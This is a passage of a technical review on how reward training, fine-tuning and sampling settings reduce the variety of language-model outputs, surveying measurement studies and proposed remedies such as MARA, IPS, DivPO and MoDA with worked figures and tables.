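The effect of selection can become permanent when developers train a model on the selected outputs. Beirami and colleagues give the example of Llama 2, whose developers used best-of-n outputs for further fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model then generates fewer answers like the rejected ones, even before any further selection.

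Selection also magnifies any narrowing that training has caused. If training reduces tea from 40% of a model's answers to 10%, and coffee always scores higher, selection reduces tea's share further.

| Tea's share of replies | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 40% | 10% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 31% | 1.2% |
| Best-of-4 | 2.6% | 0.01% |
| Both | 0.9% | 1 in 45 million |

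Training makes tea four times rarer in a single draw and 256 times rarer under best-of-4, because the factor of four applies to each of the four draws. Truncation adds a threshold below which an output is never produced. If training had reduced tea to 4%, and the two drinks differed in a single token, top-p at 0.95 would remove tea completely.

Even high-scoring answers can be lost if they are rare, because a selector can only choose from what the model produces. If training reduces such an answer's probability from 1% to 0.1%, its chance of appearing among 16 samples falls from 15% to 1.6%. Drawing more samples would make it more likely to appear, but by Huang and colleagues' bound it would also make the scorer's errors more likely to affect the choice. If the same reward model guides both training and selection, an answer that it scores too low is less likely to be sampled, and less likely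 to be selected if it is sampled. These figures come from the formulas, and a direct test would require running the same selectors on checkpoints from before and after reward training.

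## Measurements of released models and their users

The variety in a chatbot's answers depends on pretraining, imitation training, score training and the settings the company uses to run the model. Sampling a released model shows only their combined effect, not how much of it came from optimising a score.

### Similar answers within and between models

Jiang and colleagues took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with ChatGPT and drew 50 answers to each from 25 models, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. For each model and request, they averaged the embedding similarity over all pairs of answers. 79% of these averages exceeded 0.8, while answers to unrelated requests had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Answers from two different models to the same request were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social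 media page about wealth and success.

Comparing these figures with those for unrelated requests makes them look more dramatic than they are. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and usually a length, which all raise their similarity even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed answers from 43 of the original study's models and looked only at pairs that gave different ideas for the same request. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, depending on the method used to identify ideas, and 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8.

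The original study reports that 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8 in a run with a sampling rule meant to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some convergence remains, because that is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Their ratio is rough, however, because the study describes the 61.2% as a share of pairs, but the chart it refers to appears to show averages per request. A share of averages isn't comparable with a share of pairs.

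For each request, Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. The count would be one if every model had its own distinct way of answering, and about 22 if nothing in an answer showed which model wrote it. Nobody has measured the count for 25 human writers, so it is hard to say whether eight is a lot.

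Their best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. When they plotted the answers in two dimensions, they saw two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models and had a language model label what each of the 750 answers compared time to. Some answers offered several comparisons. The river appeared in 80.5% of answers and the weaver in 13.6%. In 2,150 answers from the original study's models, the river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%.

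So the answers form one dominant group with a long tail of rare metaphors, rather than the two clusters claimed, but this doesn't make the models look more varied. Counting every comparison, the newer models' answers contained 6.2 effective metaphors, but 132 of the answers offered several metaphors, and most of those came from five of the models. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, the effective number was only 1.9. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried. Over all 12, the most common idea accounted for 39% of answers, and there were 3.3 effective ideas.

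People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human writers might choose that metaphor very often too. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers to three prompts to check this, but didn't use the answers because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Neither study compared models before and after optimisation against a score, so neither can show that this stage caused the repetition. Jiang and colleagues list pretraining data, alignment, memorisation and contamination among the possible causes.

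### Counting distinct answers

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) aims to measure how many useful alternatives a model offers a user, which embedding similarity doesn't show. It counts two answers as different only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot and different character names count as one. The researchers labelled 1,000 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a small classifier on them. On 100 further pairs, the classifier agreed with their labels 79% of the time according to the main text, or 71% according to the appendix.

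One study sampled ten answers to each of 1,100 prompts from 20 models and scored how useful the answers would be to someone who may stop reading after any of them. A reward model grades each answer from 1 to 10, but an answer equivalent to an earlier one counts as zero. The score is a weighted average of these grades, with each answer given 80% of the weight of the one before. Ten different perfect answers would score 10, and the same perfect answer ten times would score 2.2.

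| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.7 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.8 | 2.4 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's usefulness was barely higher than that of a model that always repeats one perfect answer. Small models generally gave more distinct answers than large ones from the same family. Much of Llama 3.2 1B's variety was of little use because its answers were often poor. But Gemma 2 2B had the highest usefulness of all 20 models, so its extra answers can't all have been mistakes. The grades come from a reward model, which may underrate good but unusual answers.

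For a human comparison, eight of the researchers answered 100 of the prompts themselves. Although all eight worked or studied at one university, their answers were more varied than those of most of the models. When asked for the best car to buy in 2023, they named eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five of the answers printed in the paper. When asked to roll a 20-sided die, GPT-4o gave 14, 17, 15, 17 and 13.

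The die is the clearer failure, since it should land on every number equally often. Recommending the same car every time is less clearly wrong, because one person would probably do the same and a user may want a chatbot to be just as consistent. But millions of people consult the same chatbot, so a slight preference for one car could displace many others that are equally good. The benchmark shows this narrowing but can't establish that score training caused it, because all 20 models had already been through their developers' tuning. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact counts are weak evidence about current chatbots.

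### A million poems

Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, collected a much larger sample. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 subjects and had each of 19 models write a prompt for every combination. Sixteen openly available models then answered each prompt, producing 1.13 million poems, or about 70,000 per model.

Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Other patterns were each specific to one model family. Google's Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%. Mistral's Ministral models opened 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush". So models can share some patterns and still be easy to tell apart, which an average similarity score doesn't show.

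To measure repetition in rhyme, the researchers ranked each model's rhyming pairs by how many poems they appeared in. The most common 1% of pairs accounted for 31% to 50% of all uses, depending on the model, compared with 12% in a collection of published human poems. The most common 1% of words accounted for 46% to 62% of uses in the models' poems and 25% in the human ones.

Part of this gap comes from the size of the collections, since the human one has only 1,442 poems. Larger collections contain more distinct rhymes, most of them rare, so the top 1% includes more pairs. Gemma 3 27B used about 20,000 distinct pairs, so its top 1% contains 200, while a small collection with 2,000 distinct pairs would have only 20. The human share would therefore be lower even if people and models chose rhymes in the same way. Matthews and Hamilton also warn that the human collection isn't balanced by form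 or subject, and that published poets are an exceptional group. A fairer test would compare equal numbers of human and model poems on the same subjects.

There is better evidence that the models produce rare rhymes. Even the model with the fewest rhymed at least 3,794 different words, counting only rhymes at most two lines apart. Matthews and Hamilton conclude that the models are capable of variety but "lazy". However, this variety is spread over 3,720 combinations of form and subject, with only 19 poems per model for each. A poem about prison may need rhymes that a poem about spring doesn't, so a model can use thousands of rhymes overall and still give very few to someone who keeps asking for the same kind of poem. Some of the rare words are also errors, such as "unwavsystem", which Olmo models produced, presumably in place of "unwav'ring".

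A long tail of rare words shows that tuning did not remove everything unusual. Matthews and Hamilton sampled only the final, tuned version of each model, so their results can't show how much tuning removed.

### Factual claims compared with a web search

Repetition may matter more on factual topics than in poems, because it can determine what people learn. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, using 200 prompt templates such as a request for an essay. They ran each model with and without retrieved web pages, which gave about 1.7 million answers.

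Another model split these answers into 70 million claims. The researchers grouped claims that implied one another and calculated the effective number of different claims per topic. Before calculating this number, they reduced the samples so that each covered about the same estimated share of the claims its source would produce. Otherwise, a repetitive model's sample would have been more complete than a varied model's.

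GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged 2,621 effective claims per topic. The top 40 Google results for each topic averaged 3,110, which is 18.7% more, so GPT-5 was 15.7% less varied than the search results. The University of Copenhagen's press release about the study, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), reverses the comparison by describing GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied than Google. TechRadar's *AI chatbots are slowly choking humanity* also reverses it, but gives 18.5%.

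The true gap may be larger, because the search results covered a smaller share of the web's content than the samples covered of the models' possible output. But the study didn't check whether claims were true or relevant, so some of the web's extra variety may consist of errors. It also compared large collections of text, so it doesn't show whether someone who reads the first search result learns a wider range of things than someone who reads one chatbot answer.

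Proportionally, the gap between GPT-5 and Google was slightly smaller than the effect of model size and much smaller than the effect of adding retrieved web pages.

| Change | Effective claims |
|---|---|
| Adding retrieved web pages | 940 → 1,596 |
| Small model instead of medium | 910 → 1,130 |
| Large model instead of medium | 910 → 724 |

These estimates come from statistical models that allow for differences between the language models. The benefit of retrieval may be smaller in practice, because the researchers deliberately shuffled which relevant passages each prompt received. A chatbot that retrieves the same pages every time would gain less. The benefit was also larger for countries whose topics returned more varied search results, such as the United States, where the researchers ran their searches.

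Newer models made more varied claims than older ones in every family except Qwen, with the largest gains in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. This counts against the idea that chatbots are steadily becoming narrower, at least on factual topics. Developers changed the pretraining data and much else between versions, so the gains don't show that score training is harmless. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models are less varied because they memorise more, which would be an effect of pretraining. They tested no base models, so they can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of tuning.

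For eight countries, the researchers also checked which of the models' claims about local people and events matched the English and local-language Wikipedias. The answers reflected the English Wikipedia significantly more in five countries, and the local-language one significantly more in none. The prompts were in English, so a person asking in the local language might get different answers. The models may be omitting well-documented local accounts because these were rare in their pretraining text, which could happen without any optimisation against a score.

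Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, count only valid answers, explanations and ways of reasoning. They report that leading models often reduce a large set of valid answers to a few standard ones. The missing variety was therefore not only error, but the finding does not show which stage of training removed it.

### Base models against tuned ones

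*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares one base model, Llama 3.1, with four tuned versions of it. Three come from successive stages of the Tulu 3 recipe, which applies SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The fourth is Meta's Llama-Instruct. The paper uses tasks in which every option is equally good, so a model that loses variety is losing valid answers.

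The simplest task was to name a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base models spread their answers fairly evenly, though they chose 7 most often. By a standard statistical measure, the tuned models were roughly ten times as far from an even spread, or more, and Llama-Instruct answered 7 most of the time. The tuned model trained only with SFT was the closest to even. Tuning appears to have exaggerated a preference that the base models already had.

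When the models had to produce ten such numbers in a row, some of the large tuned models used the numbers more evenly than the base model did because they avoided repeats. The most common result for every tuned model was a sequence with no repeated number, which would happen by chance only about once in 650 sequences. A model's answers can therefore be evenly spread and still follow a very predictable pattern.

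The models also played two games against a program that was given the probability of each move and chose the best reply to the most likely one. Scores are the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. A perfectly random player would average 0 in rock-paper-scissors and 71.4 in hide-and-seek, where the model chose one of seven hiding places.

| | Base | SFT | SFT and DPO | Full Tulu recipe |
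|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | −21.6 | −25.4 | −34.9 | −40.1 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | −15.0 | −21.3 | −34.0 | −33.6 |
| Hide-and-seek, 8B | 33.8 | −18.2 | −50.0 | −55.2 |
| Hide-and-seek, 70B | 51.0 | 6.2 | −30.2 | −33.6 |

In hide-and-seek, SFT caused more than half of the total decline at both model sizes. In rock-paper-scissors, it caused only a fifth to a third, and DPO caused most of the rest. The final reinforcement learning stage made little difference in three of the four rows. This is fairly direct evidence that training on preferences made the models more predictable than imitation alone had. But it comes from one recipe with one set of training data, and the scores measure only how exploitable a model is in a game. The base and tuned models also received their instructions in different formats, which may account for some of the decline between the base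 and SFT models.

Even before tuning, the 70B model's choices of a single number were further from an even spread than the 8B model's. The lower variety of large models in NoveltyBench and in Wright and colleagues' study may therefore partly predate any training against a score.

West and Potts asked the 70B models for four-line poems on everyday subjects such as coffee and sleep. People compared pairs of poems from the base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tulu model, judging originality, pleasantness and overall preference in separate sets of comparisons. They judged the base model's poem the most original on all four subjects and the most pleasant on none, and they preferred it on only one.

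Preference correlated with pleasantness (an average rank correlation of 0.34) but not with originality (−0.08). A reward model trained on such preferences would be unlikely to learn to score original poems higher. The contest doesn't show that this is how the tuned models lost their originality, because it left out the SFT and DPO versions. It was also small, with five poems per model on each subject.

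### Opinion surveys

Surveys provide a human distribution of answers to compare with a model's, which most of these tests lack. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared several models' answers to multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls with those of 60 groups of Americans. The mismatch between the models and the groups was about as large as the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change.

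"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" tested both base models and models tuned on human feedback. OpenAI's feedback-tuned models leaned towards the views of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. One of them, text-davinci-003, assigned more than 99% probability to approving of Joe Biden's performance as president, a question on which Americans were divided. This is consistent with preference collapse, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of optimising against a score, because the tuned models had also learned from example answers. The models tested are now several generations old.

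In their more recent survey experiments, described earlier, Skobelev and colleagues also found a large mismatch with public opinion in all four small instruction-tuned models before fine-tuning on survey data. But one model's answers were about as varied as the human respondents', so a mismatch doesn't always mean a collapse in variety. The experiments had no base models for comparison, so it's unclear how much instruction tuning contributed to the mismatch.

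### People who write with a model

A model with a narrow range of outputs doesn't necessarily narrow its users' work, since they can reject or rewrite its suggestions. Padmakumar and He (2024) tested this in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* Participants wrote argumentative essays with suggestions from either the base model GPT-3 or the feedback-tuned InstructGPT, or without help. Essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more alike than those written without help, but essays written with GPT-3 were not.

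The difference came mainly from the text the model contributed. The parts people wrote themselves stayed about as varied as before, so there was little sign that the suggestions had narrowed their own ideas. Of the experiments with users described here, this one offers the best evidence about causes, because it included a base model. It shows an effect of tuning as a whole, but can't separate the effects of imitation and score training because InstructGPT had been through both.

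Later experiments found different effects on how varied a group's ideas are. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, offered some writers story ideas from GPT-4. Readers judged their stories more creative than those written without help, but the stories were more similar to one another. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2025), participants saw ideas from earlier participants, from ChatGPT or from both before suggesting their own. Seeing many ChatGPT ideas made the group's ideas more varied, though individual ideas were no more creative.

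The results may differ because the experiments used different comparison groups. Doshi and Hauser compared writers given AI ideas with writers given none, whereas Ashkinaze and colleagues compared AI ideas with ideas from other people, which can also make a group converge. Neither experiment included a base model, so the narrowing Doshi and Hauser found could come from giving many writers the same source of ideas, regardless of how that source was trained.

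## Experiments that try to restore suppressed answers

If changing only one part of a model's training, such as the penalty or the choice of training pairs, restores valid answers, that part probably helped to suppress them. The inference is weaker when a remedy adds a new pressure instead of removing an old one, because a bonus for variety, for example, can raise variety regardless of what lowered it.

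### Cancelling the reference model's preferences

At the optimum under a KL penalty, the probabilities of two equally good answers keep the ratio they had in the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues' method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards to cancel that ratio. In the earlier example, the reference model writes a common correct proof 30% of the time, a rare correct one 2% of the time and wrong proofs otherwise. Suppose the developer sets the penalty weight β to 0.1 and the reward threshold τ for a good answer to 1. For each batch of sampled answers, the algorithm does the following.

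1. Among the answers that reach τ, it picks the one with the highest probability under the reference model. This is the anchor z, here the common proof.
2. It gives every answer y that reaches τ a new reward, R(z) + β[log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]. The common proof still gets 1. The rare proof gets 1 + 0.1 × log 15, or about 1.27.
3. It leaves all other rewards alone, so wrong proofs still get 0.
4. It updates the model with the new rewards and the usual KL penalty.

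| | Reference model | Optimum, original rewards | Optimum, MARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common proof | 30% | 94% | 50% |
| Rare proof | 2% | 6% | 50% |
| Wrong proofs | 68% | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The bonus exactly offsets the reference model's preference. For a good answer, the new reward minus the KL penalty comes to

R(z) + β log π_ref(z) − β log π(y),

in which the answer's own reference probability no longer appears. Among good answers, the penalty has become an entropy bonus. Bad answers still get the ordinary penalty. MARA also ignores any difference in quality above τ, since every good answer starts from the anchor's reward.

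Nearly all the ordinary runs collapsed in the experiment with the numbers 1 and 2, but many runs with MARA learned both to use the required format and to give the two numbers almost equally often. This supports the view that the imbalance in the reference model mattered. However, a standing bonus for the rarer number would also counteract the larger updates that common answers receive, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

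GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts against a reward model. They then tested it on a set of creative prompts and scored its answers with a different reward model. One of the training methods they tried was RLOO, which is related to GRPO and compares each sample's reward with the average reward of the others.

| | Test reward | EAD | Semantic diversity | Distinct answers |
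|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.0 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 4.0 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.9 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.1 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.6 |

GX-Chen and colleagues say on their project page that MARA improves diversity without reducing quality. The rewards support the claim about quality, but the evidence on diversity is mixed. Neither version of MARA had higher semantic diversity than GRPO, and both scored below the untrained model. The better version gave 0.7 more distinct answers than GRPO, but each model's count has a standard error of about 0.25. GRPO had also barely reduced the number of distinct answers, so there was little loss to reverse.

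MARA bases its bonus on the probability of the whole text, which may explain why it raised the variety of words more than the variety of meanings. A long-winded version of the usual joke is also improbable, so it earns a bonus if its score still reaches τ. MARA also can't give a bonus to a joke that never appears in a batch.

### Probability in proportion to reward

Sinha and colleagues correct for how often the model currently gives an answer instead of how often the reference model gave it. Their inverse probability scaling (IPS) divides each reward r by the answer's current probability p. In their simplified model, the logit of answer i then changes at the rate

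rᵢ − pᵢ Σ r,

where the sum runs over the rewards of all possible answers. If two answers both have a reward of 1 and the model gives them 75% and 25% of the time, their logits change at rates of −0.5 and +0.5. The gap closes until each answer has half the probability. With unequal rewards, the process settles where each answer's probability is its share of the total reward.

In training, the method estimates p from the sampled group. Suppose a group of 16 contains 12 copies of correct answer A, 3 of correct answer B and one wrong answer. Each A gets 1/(12/16), or 1.33, and each B gets 5.33, so the two answers get the same total. After GRPO's usual normalisation, the advantage is 2.0 for each B, −0.4 for each A and −1.2 for the wrong answer. Training therefore makes A less likely, even though it is correct, because the model gives it too often. A floor on the estimated frequency keeps the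 weights of very rare answers from becoming extreme.

FlowRL also aims to match the distribution of rewards. It adapts generative flow networks, which learn the total reward Z and, in their basic form, train the model until Zπ(y) equals r(y) for every answer. Sinha and colleagues compared it with GRPO and IPS on HypoSpace, a collection of reasoning puzzles, each with a known, finite set of valid answers. In one type of puzzle, the task is to find causal graphs that fit the results of some experiments. The table shows the share of valid answers that appeared in the trained model's samples.

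| | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| IPS with GRPO | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

This is strong evidence that how often an answer appears in the sample affects whether the model still gives it after training, because the comparison counts only valid answers and IPS changes only the rewards. It doesn't show how many answers IPS restored, because Sinha and colleagues give no figures for the model before training.

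FlowRL did worse than GRPO on two of the three tasks, although it aims to match the reward distribution and so should do better. In a separate grid experiment, its distance from the target distribution was the same as GRPO's to two significant figures. Poor tuning could explain these results, so they are weak evidence about FlowRL itself.

IPS was also sensitive to its settings. On the causal puzzles, recovery was 18% with groups of 4 and between 26% and 35% with groups of 32, depending on the floor. The 43.9% in the table is the best result from the 15 combinations tried, though even the worst did better than GRPO.

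IPS depends on recognising when two answers are the same. If a group contains 16 differently worded jokes and the program treats each as unique, it estimates the frequency of each as 1/16. All the rewards then grow by the same factor, which normalisation removes, so IPS has no effect. Sinha and colleagues also found that the grid agent with two equally good end points kept visiting both but used only a few of the routes to each. The equivalent in a language model would be keeping both ideas but repeating the same wordings.

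Making probability proportional to reward is also a questionable aim when the reward comes from human comparisons. A Bradley-Terry reward model determines only the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to all of them changes nothing in ordinary RLHF. Under a proportional target, however, it would change the split between two answers with rewards of 1 and 2 from 33/67 to 48/52. Weak answers can also take most of the probability if there are enough of them. If one good answer has a reward of 1 and a hundred poor ones have 0.1 each, the good answer gets only 9%.

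### Matching the reward model's preferences

Xiao and colleagues avoid these problems by making a response's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, which reproduces the raters' odds of preferring one response to another under the Bradley-Terry model. Their method, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with the entropy bonus −log π(y), so the optimal policy no longer depends on the reference model. The pure version had produced unnatural text, so they tested a conditional version in which a parameter α controls how probable text must be to count as natural. Setting α to 1 gives ordinary RLHF.

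To measure the match, they drew two responses to each prompt and compared the model's relative probabilities for them with those implied by the reward model. The divergence in the table is the average KL divergence between these two sets of probabilities.

| | Llama-2-7B, RLHF | Llama-2-7B, matching | OPT-1.3B, RLHF | OPT-1.3B, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 2.23 | 1.57 | 1.16 | 0.68 |
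| Entropy | 1.05 | 0.79 | 1.85 | 1.71 |
| Perplexity | 4.82 | 5.64 | 6.81 | 7.08 |
| Average length in tokens | 108 | 254 | 110 | 229 |

The divergence fell by 29% and 41%, but entropy also fell, so matching the reward model more closely did not make the text more varied. Length may also explain part of the improvement. Many of the matched models' average lengths are between 253 and 257 tokens, which suggests that most answers may have reached a length limit. The probability ratio between two responses tends to be less extreme when they are the same length, which would reduce the divergence even if the model's preferences had not changed.

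The experiment shows that the KL penalty influences how far a model departs from the scorer's preferences. But these are early results from small models, and Xiao and colleagues didn't check whether minority opinions became more common, so they haven't shown that replacing the penalty brings back suppressed answers.

### Choosing rarer winners

DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, so developers can change which answers it favours by pairing them differently, without changing the objective. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called DivPO. Developers usually sample several answers, score them and pair the best with the worst. DivPO instead pairs the rarest high-scoring answer with the most common low-scoring one. A setting, ρ, determines how far an answer can be from the top or bottom score and still count as high- or low-scoring.

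Suppose four jokes score 8.0, 7.8, 3.0 and 2.0, and the first and third are common. DPO trains the model to prefer the first joke, which scores highest, to the fourth, which scores lowest. With ρ at 20%, DivPO groups the jokes that score within 1.2 points (20% of the range) of the highest or lowest score. It then trains the model to prefer the rarer high-scoring joke, the second, to the more common low-scoring one, the third. Rarity can be measured by the joke's probability under the model, by how infrequent its words are or by another model's judgement.

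In their clearest test, the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation in a fixed format. Any correctly formatted answer scored 1 and any other 0, so the score favoured no name over another. They sampled 10,000 answers from each model. The last column multiplies the published share of distinct names by the number of valid answers.

| | Valid answers | Distinct names, share of valid answers | Distinct names, approximate number |
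|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46% | 30% | 1,400 |
| DPO | 99% | 23% | 2,300 |
| Online DPO | 100% | 12% | 1,200 |
| DivPO | 99% | 50% | 4,900 |
| Online DivPO | 100% | 52% | 5,200 |

The online versions draw new samples from the model throughout training. By the published shares, ordinary DPO made names less varied, but it produced more distinct names than the untrained model because more than twice as many of its answers were valid. Online DPO did lose variety, as it produced fewer distinct names than the untrained model despite giving more than twice as many valid answers.

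The score didn't favour any name over another, so it can't explain that loss directly. Names that the model already favoured would have appeared more often among the preferred answers, and online training would have reinforced them with each new batch. DivPO reversed the loss by changing which valid answers were treated as preferred, which supports this explanation. The average reward-model score was 0.141 before training and after online DivPO, so quality did not measurably fall.

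The trade-off was clearer in creative tasks. When asked for five words that might appear in a story with a given title, models trained with DivPO at ρ = 30% produced 74.6% more distinct words than models trained with DPO, with a 6.4% lower reward. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 DivPO answers contained 58 distinct words, compared with 31 in 16 DPO answers, at the same average reward. "Witness" appeared in 11 of the DPO answers, while DivPO's most common word, "omniscient", appeared in five.

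The advantage nearly disappeared when the untrained Llama model turned the keywords into full stories. Stories written from DivPO's keywords at ρ = 20% had 784 distinct words per title and a reward of 0.1603, compared with 766 and 0.1609 for stories written from Llama's own keywords. Higher values of ρ gave more distinct words but lower rewards.

### Rewarding a group for one success

Where an automatic check exists, training can aim at pass@k directly by rewarding a group of k answers if at least one is correct. If p is the model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt, the group's chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A small increase in p raises this by

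k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

times as much. With k = 8, the factor is 7.5 on a problem the model solves 1% of the time, but only 0.06 at 50% and less than one in a million at 90%. Ordinary training gives all three problems a factor of 1. Training for pass@k therefore concentrates on problems the model rarely solves, and gains almost nothing from making an already frequent success more frequent.

This counters the loss of coverage that occurs when a model stops solving some problems while perfecting others. It does much less for a rare solution to a problem the model already solves, because eight copies of the standard proof earn the full reward. The rare proof benefits only indirectly, because training pushes less strongly towards the standard one. He and colleagues tested a reward for unlikely correct proofs, which distinguishes between proofs of the same problem and so protects a different set of answers.

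### How a diversity bonus goes wrong

A more direct approach is to reward each answer for differing from the others in its group. But this bonus is also a score, and training can raise it in useless ways. If difference is measured by distance between embeddings, an answer may earn the bonus because it is original, but also because it switches language, rambles or ignores the question.

Which answer earns the highest reward depends on how the diversity bonus is combined with quality. Suppose a good but familiar joke has a quality of 0.9 and a diversity score of 0.2, while a piece of nonsense has 0.1 and 0.9. Adding the two numbers gives the joke 1.1 and the nonsense 1.0. If diversity counts ten times as much, the nonsense gets 9.1 and the joke 2.9. DARLING, an online reinforcement learning method, multiplies quality by diversity instead, which gives the joke 0.18, the nonsense 0.09, and any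 answer with zero quality nothing.

The paper *Forty Shades of Blue* (September 2026) uses a quality gate, which gives an answer a diversity bonus only if its reward-model score passes a threshold set using five of the original model's answers to the same prompt. The bonus is the answer's distance from its nearest neighbour, so one bizarre answer can't make a group of near-copies look varied. Separate penalties discourage excessive length and a change of language.

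The method, MoDA, also gives the model six instructions, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6", and compares the resulting answers. The roles have no description, so any difference between them has to come from training. Leaving out the role is meant to recover the model's ordinary behaviour, which is useful for questions with one right answer.

The table gives results for Qwen3-8B without written reasoning. The diversity figures are averages over two creative benchmarks and two scientific idea benchmarks, and accuracy is measured on seven general tests.

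| | Embedding distance | Vendi score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.164 | 2.01 | 62.9% |
| DivPO | 0.271 | 2.79 | 66.2% |
| DARLING | 0.312 | 3.12 | 57.9% |
| MoDA | 0.419 | 3.90 | 73.2% |

About five-sixths of the accuracy gain comes from two multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, on which the untrained model already did much better when it reasoned first. With reasoning switched on, MoDA raised the seven-test average by only one point. Diversity also rose much less when measured by a separately trained classifier that predicts whether two answers differ in meaning, from 0.427 to 0.482. The classifier's scale isn't comparable with embedding distance, but MoDA's bonus directly rewards embedding distance, so some of the increase in embedding distance may be specific to that measure.

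Quality sometimes fell clearly too. On NoveltyBench with reasoning switched on, embedding distance tripled, while the quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39. One printed example is a request for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. The original model recommends *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. After training, MoDA's six roles name six different books, but four of the titles contain the word "night" or "midnight", and Michael Connelly's *The Night Fire* is a doubtful answer to the request.

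MoDA's overall success is weak evidence about what reduces diversity, because it adds a strong incentive for variety. Two variants provide better evidence. Training with the same roles but only the quality reward produced less varied answers than giving the roles to the untrained model, so optimising for quality had reduced diversity. Training on the diversity reward alone produced the most varied answers, but accuracy collapsed when the roles were in use.

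### Prescribing a mix of views

More varied outputs don't necessarily express views in the right proportions. For contested questions, Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching, which penalises departures from a chosen mix of views. Suppose the target for a travel question is an even split between planning in detail and leaving the itinerary open. A model that recommends a detailed plan 95% of the time is 0.45 from that target in total variation. If it recommended each option half the time, the distance would be zero, even if it always worded each recommendation the same way.

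This addresses the one-sided defaults that their recognition training mostly left in place. But someone has to choose a target for the default. If 70% of people prefer a detailed plan, an even split overrepresents the other side relative to its support, while matching the 70% keeps the minority view less common. On a question of fact, either mix could promote an error. The method also needs a classifier that can reliably tell which view an answer takes, because an underrepresented view that it misreads would remain underrepresented.

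### Preserving the range of subjects from pretraining

All of these methods change how a model learns from scores or preferences. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) instead addresses the variety lost during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It separates what an answer is about from how the model writes it. SFT should teach the model to write a good story about any subject, but ordinary SFT also teaches it to prefer the subjects in the training examples.

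Annotation-anchored training begins in pretraining. One model labels passages with tags such as "LOCATION: Baghdad", and the model being trained learns to generate the tags before the text. During SFT, each example answer has tags too, but the loss ignores almost all of them, so the model learns to write from the tags without learning which tags are common in the examples. When someone later asks for a story, the model first generates tags and then writes to fit them.

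The researchers trained models of three sizes and measured the entropy of features such as location and genre in their stories.

| | 0.6B | 1B | 2.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Annotation-anchored | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| Annotation-anchored, no tags when generating | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

The method closed about 85% of the gap between ordinary SFT and the base model at 2.5 billion parameters, and 73% and 56% of it for the two smaller models. Average accuracy on nine reasoning and knowledge tests was almost the same as after ordinary SFT, at 62.3% and 62.4% for the largest model.

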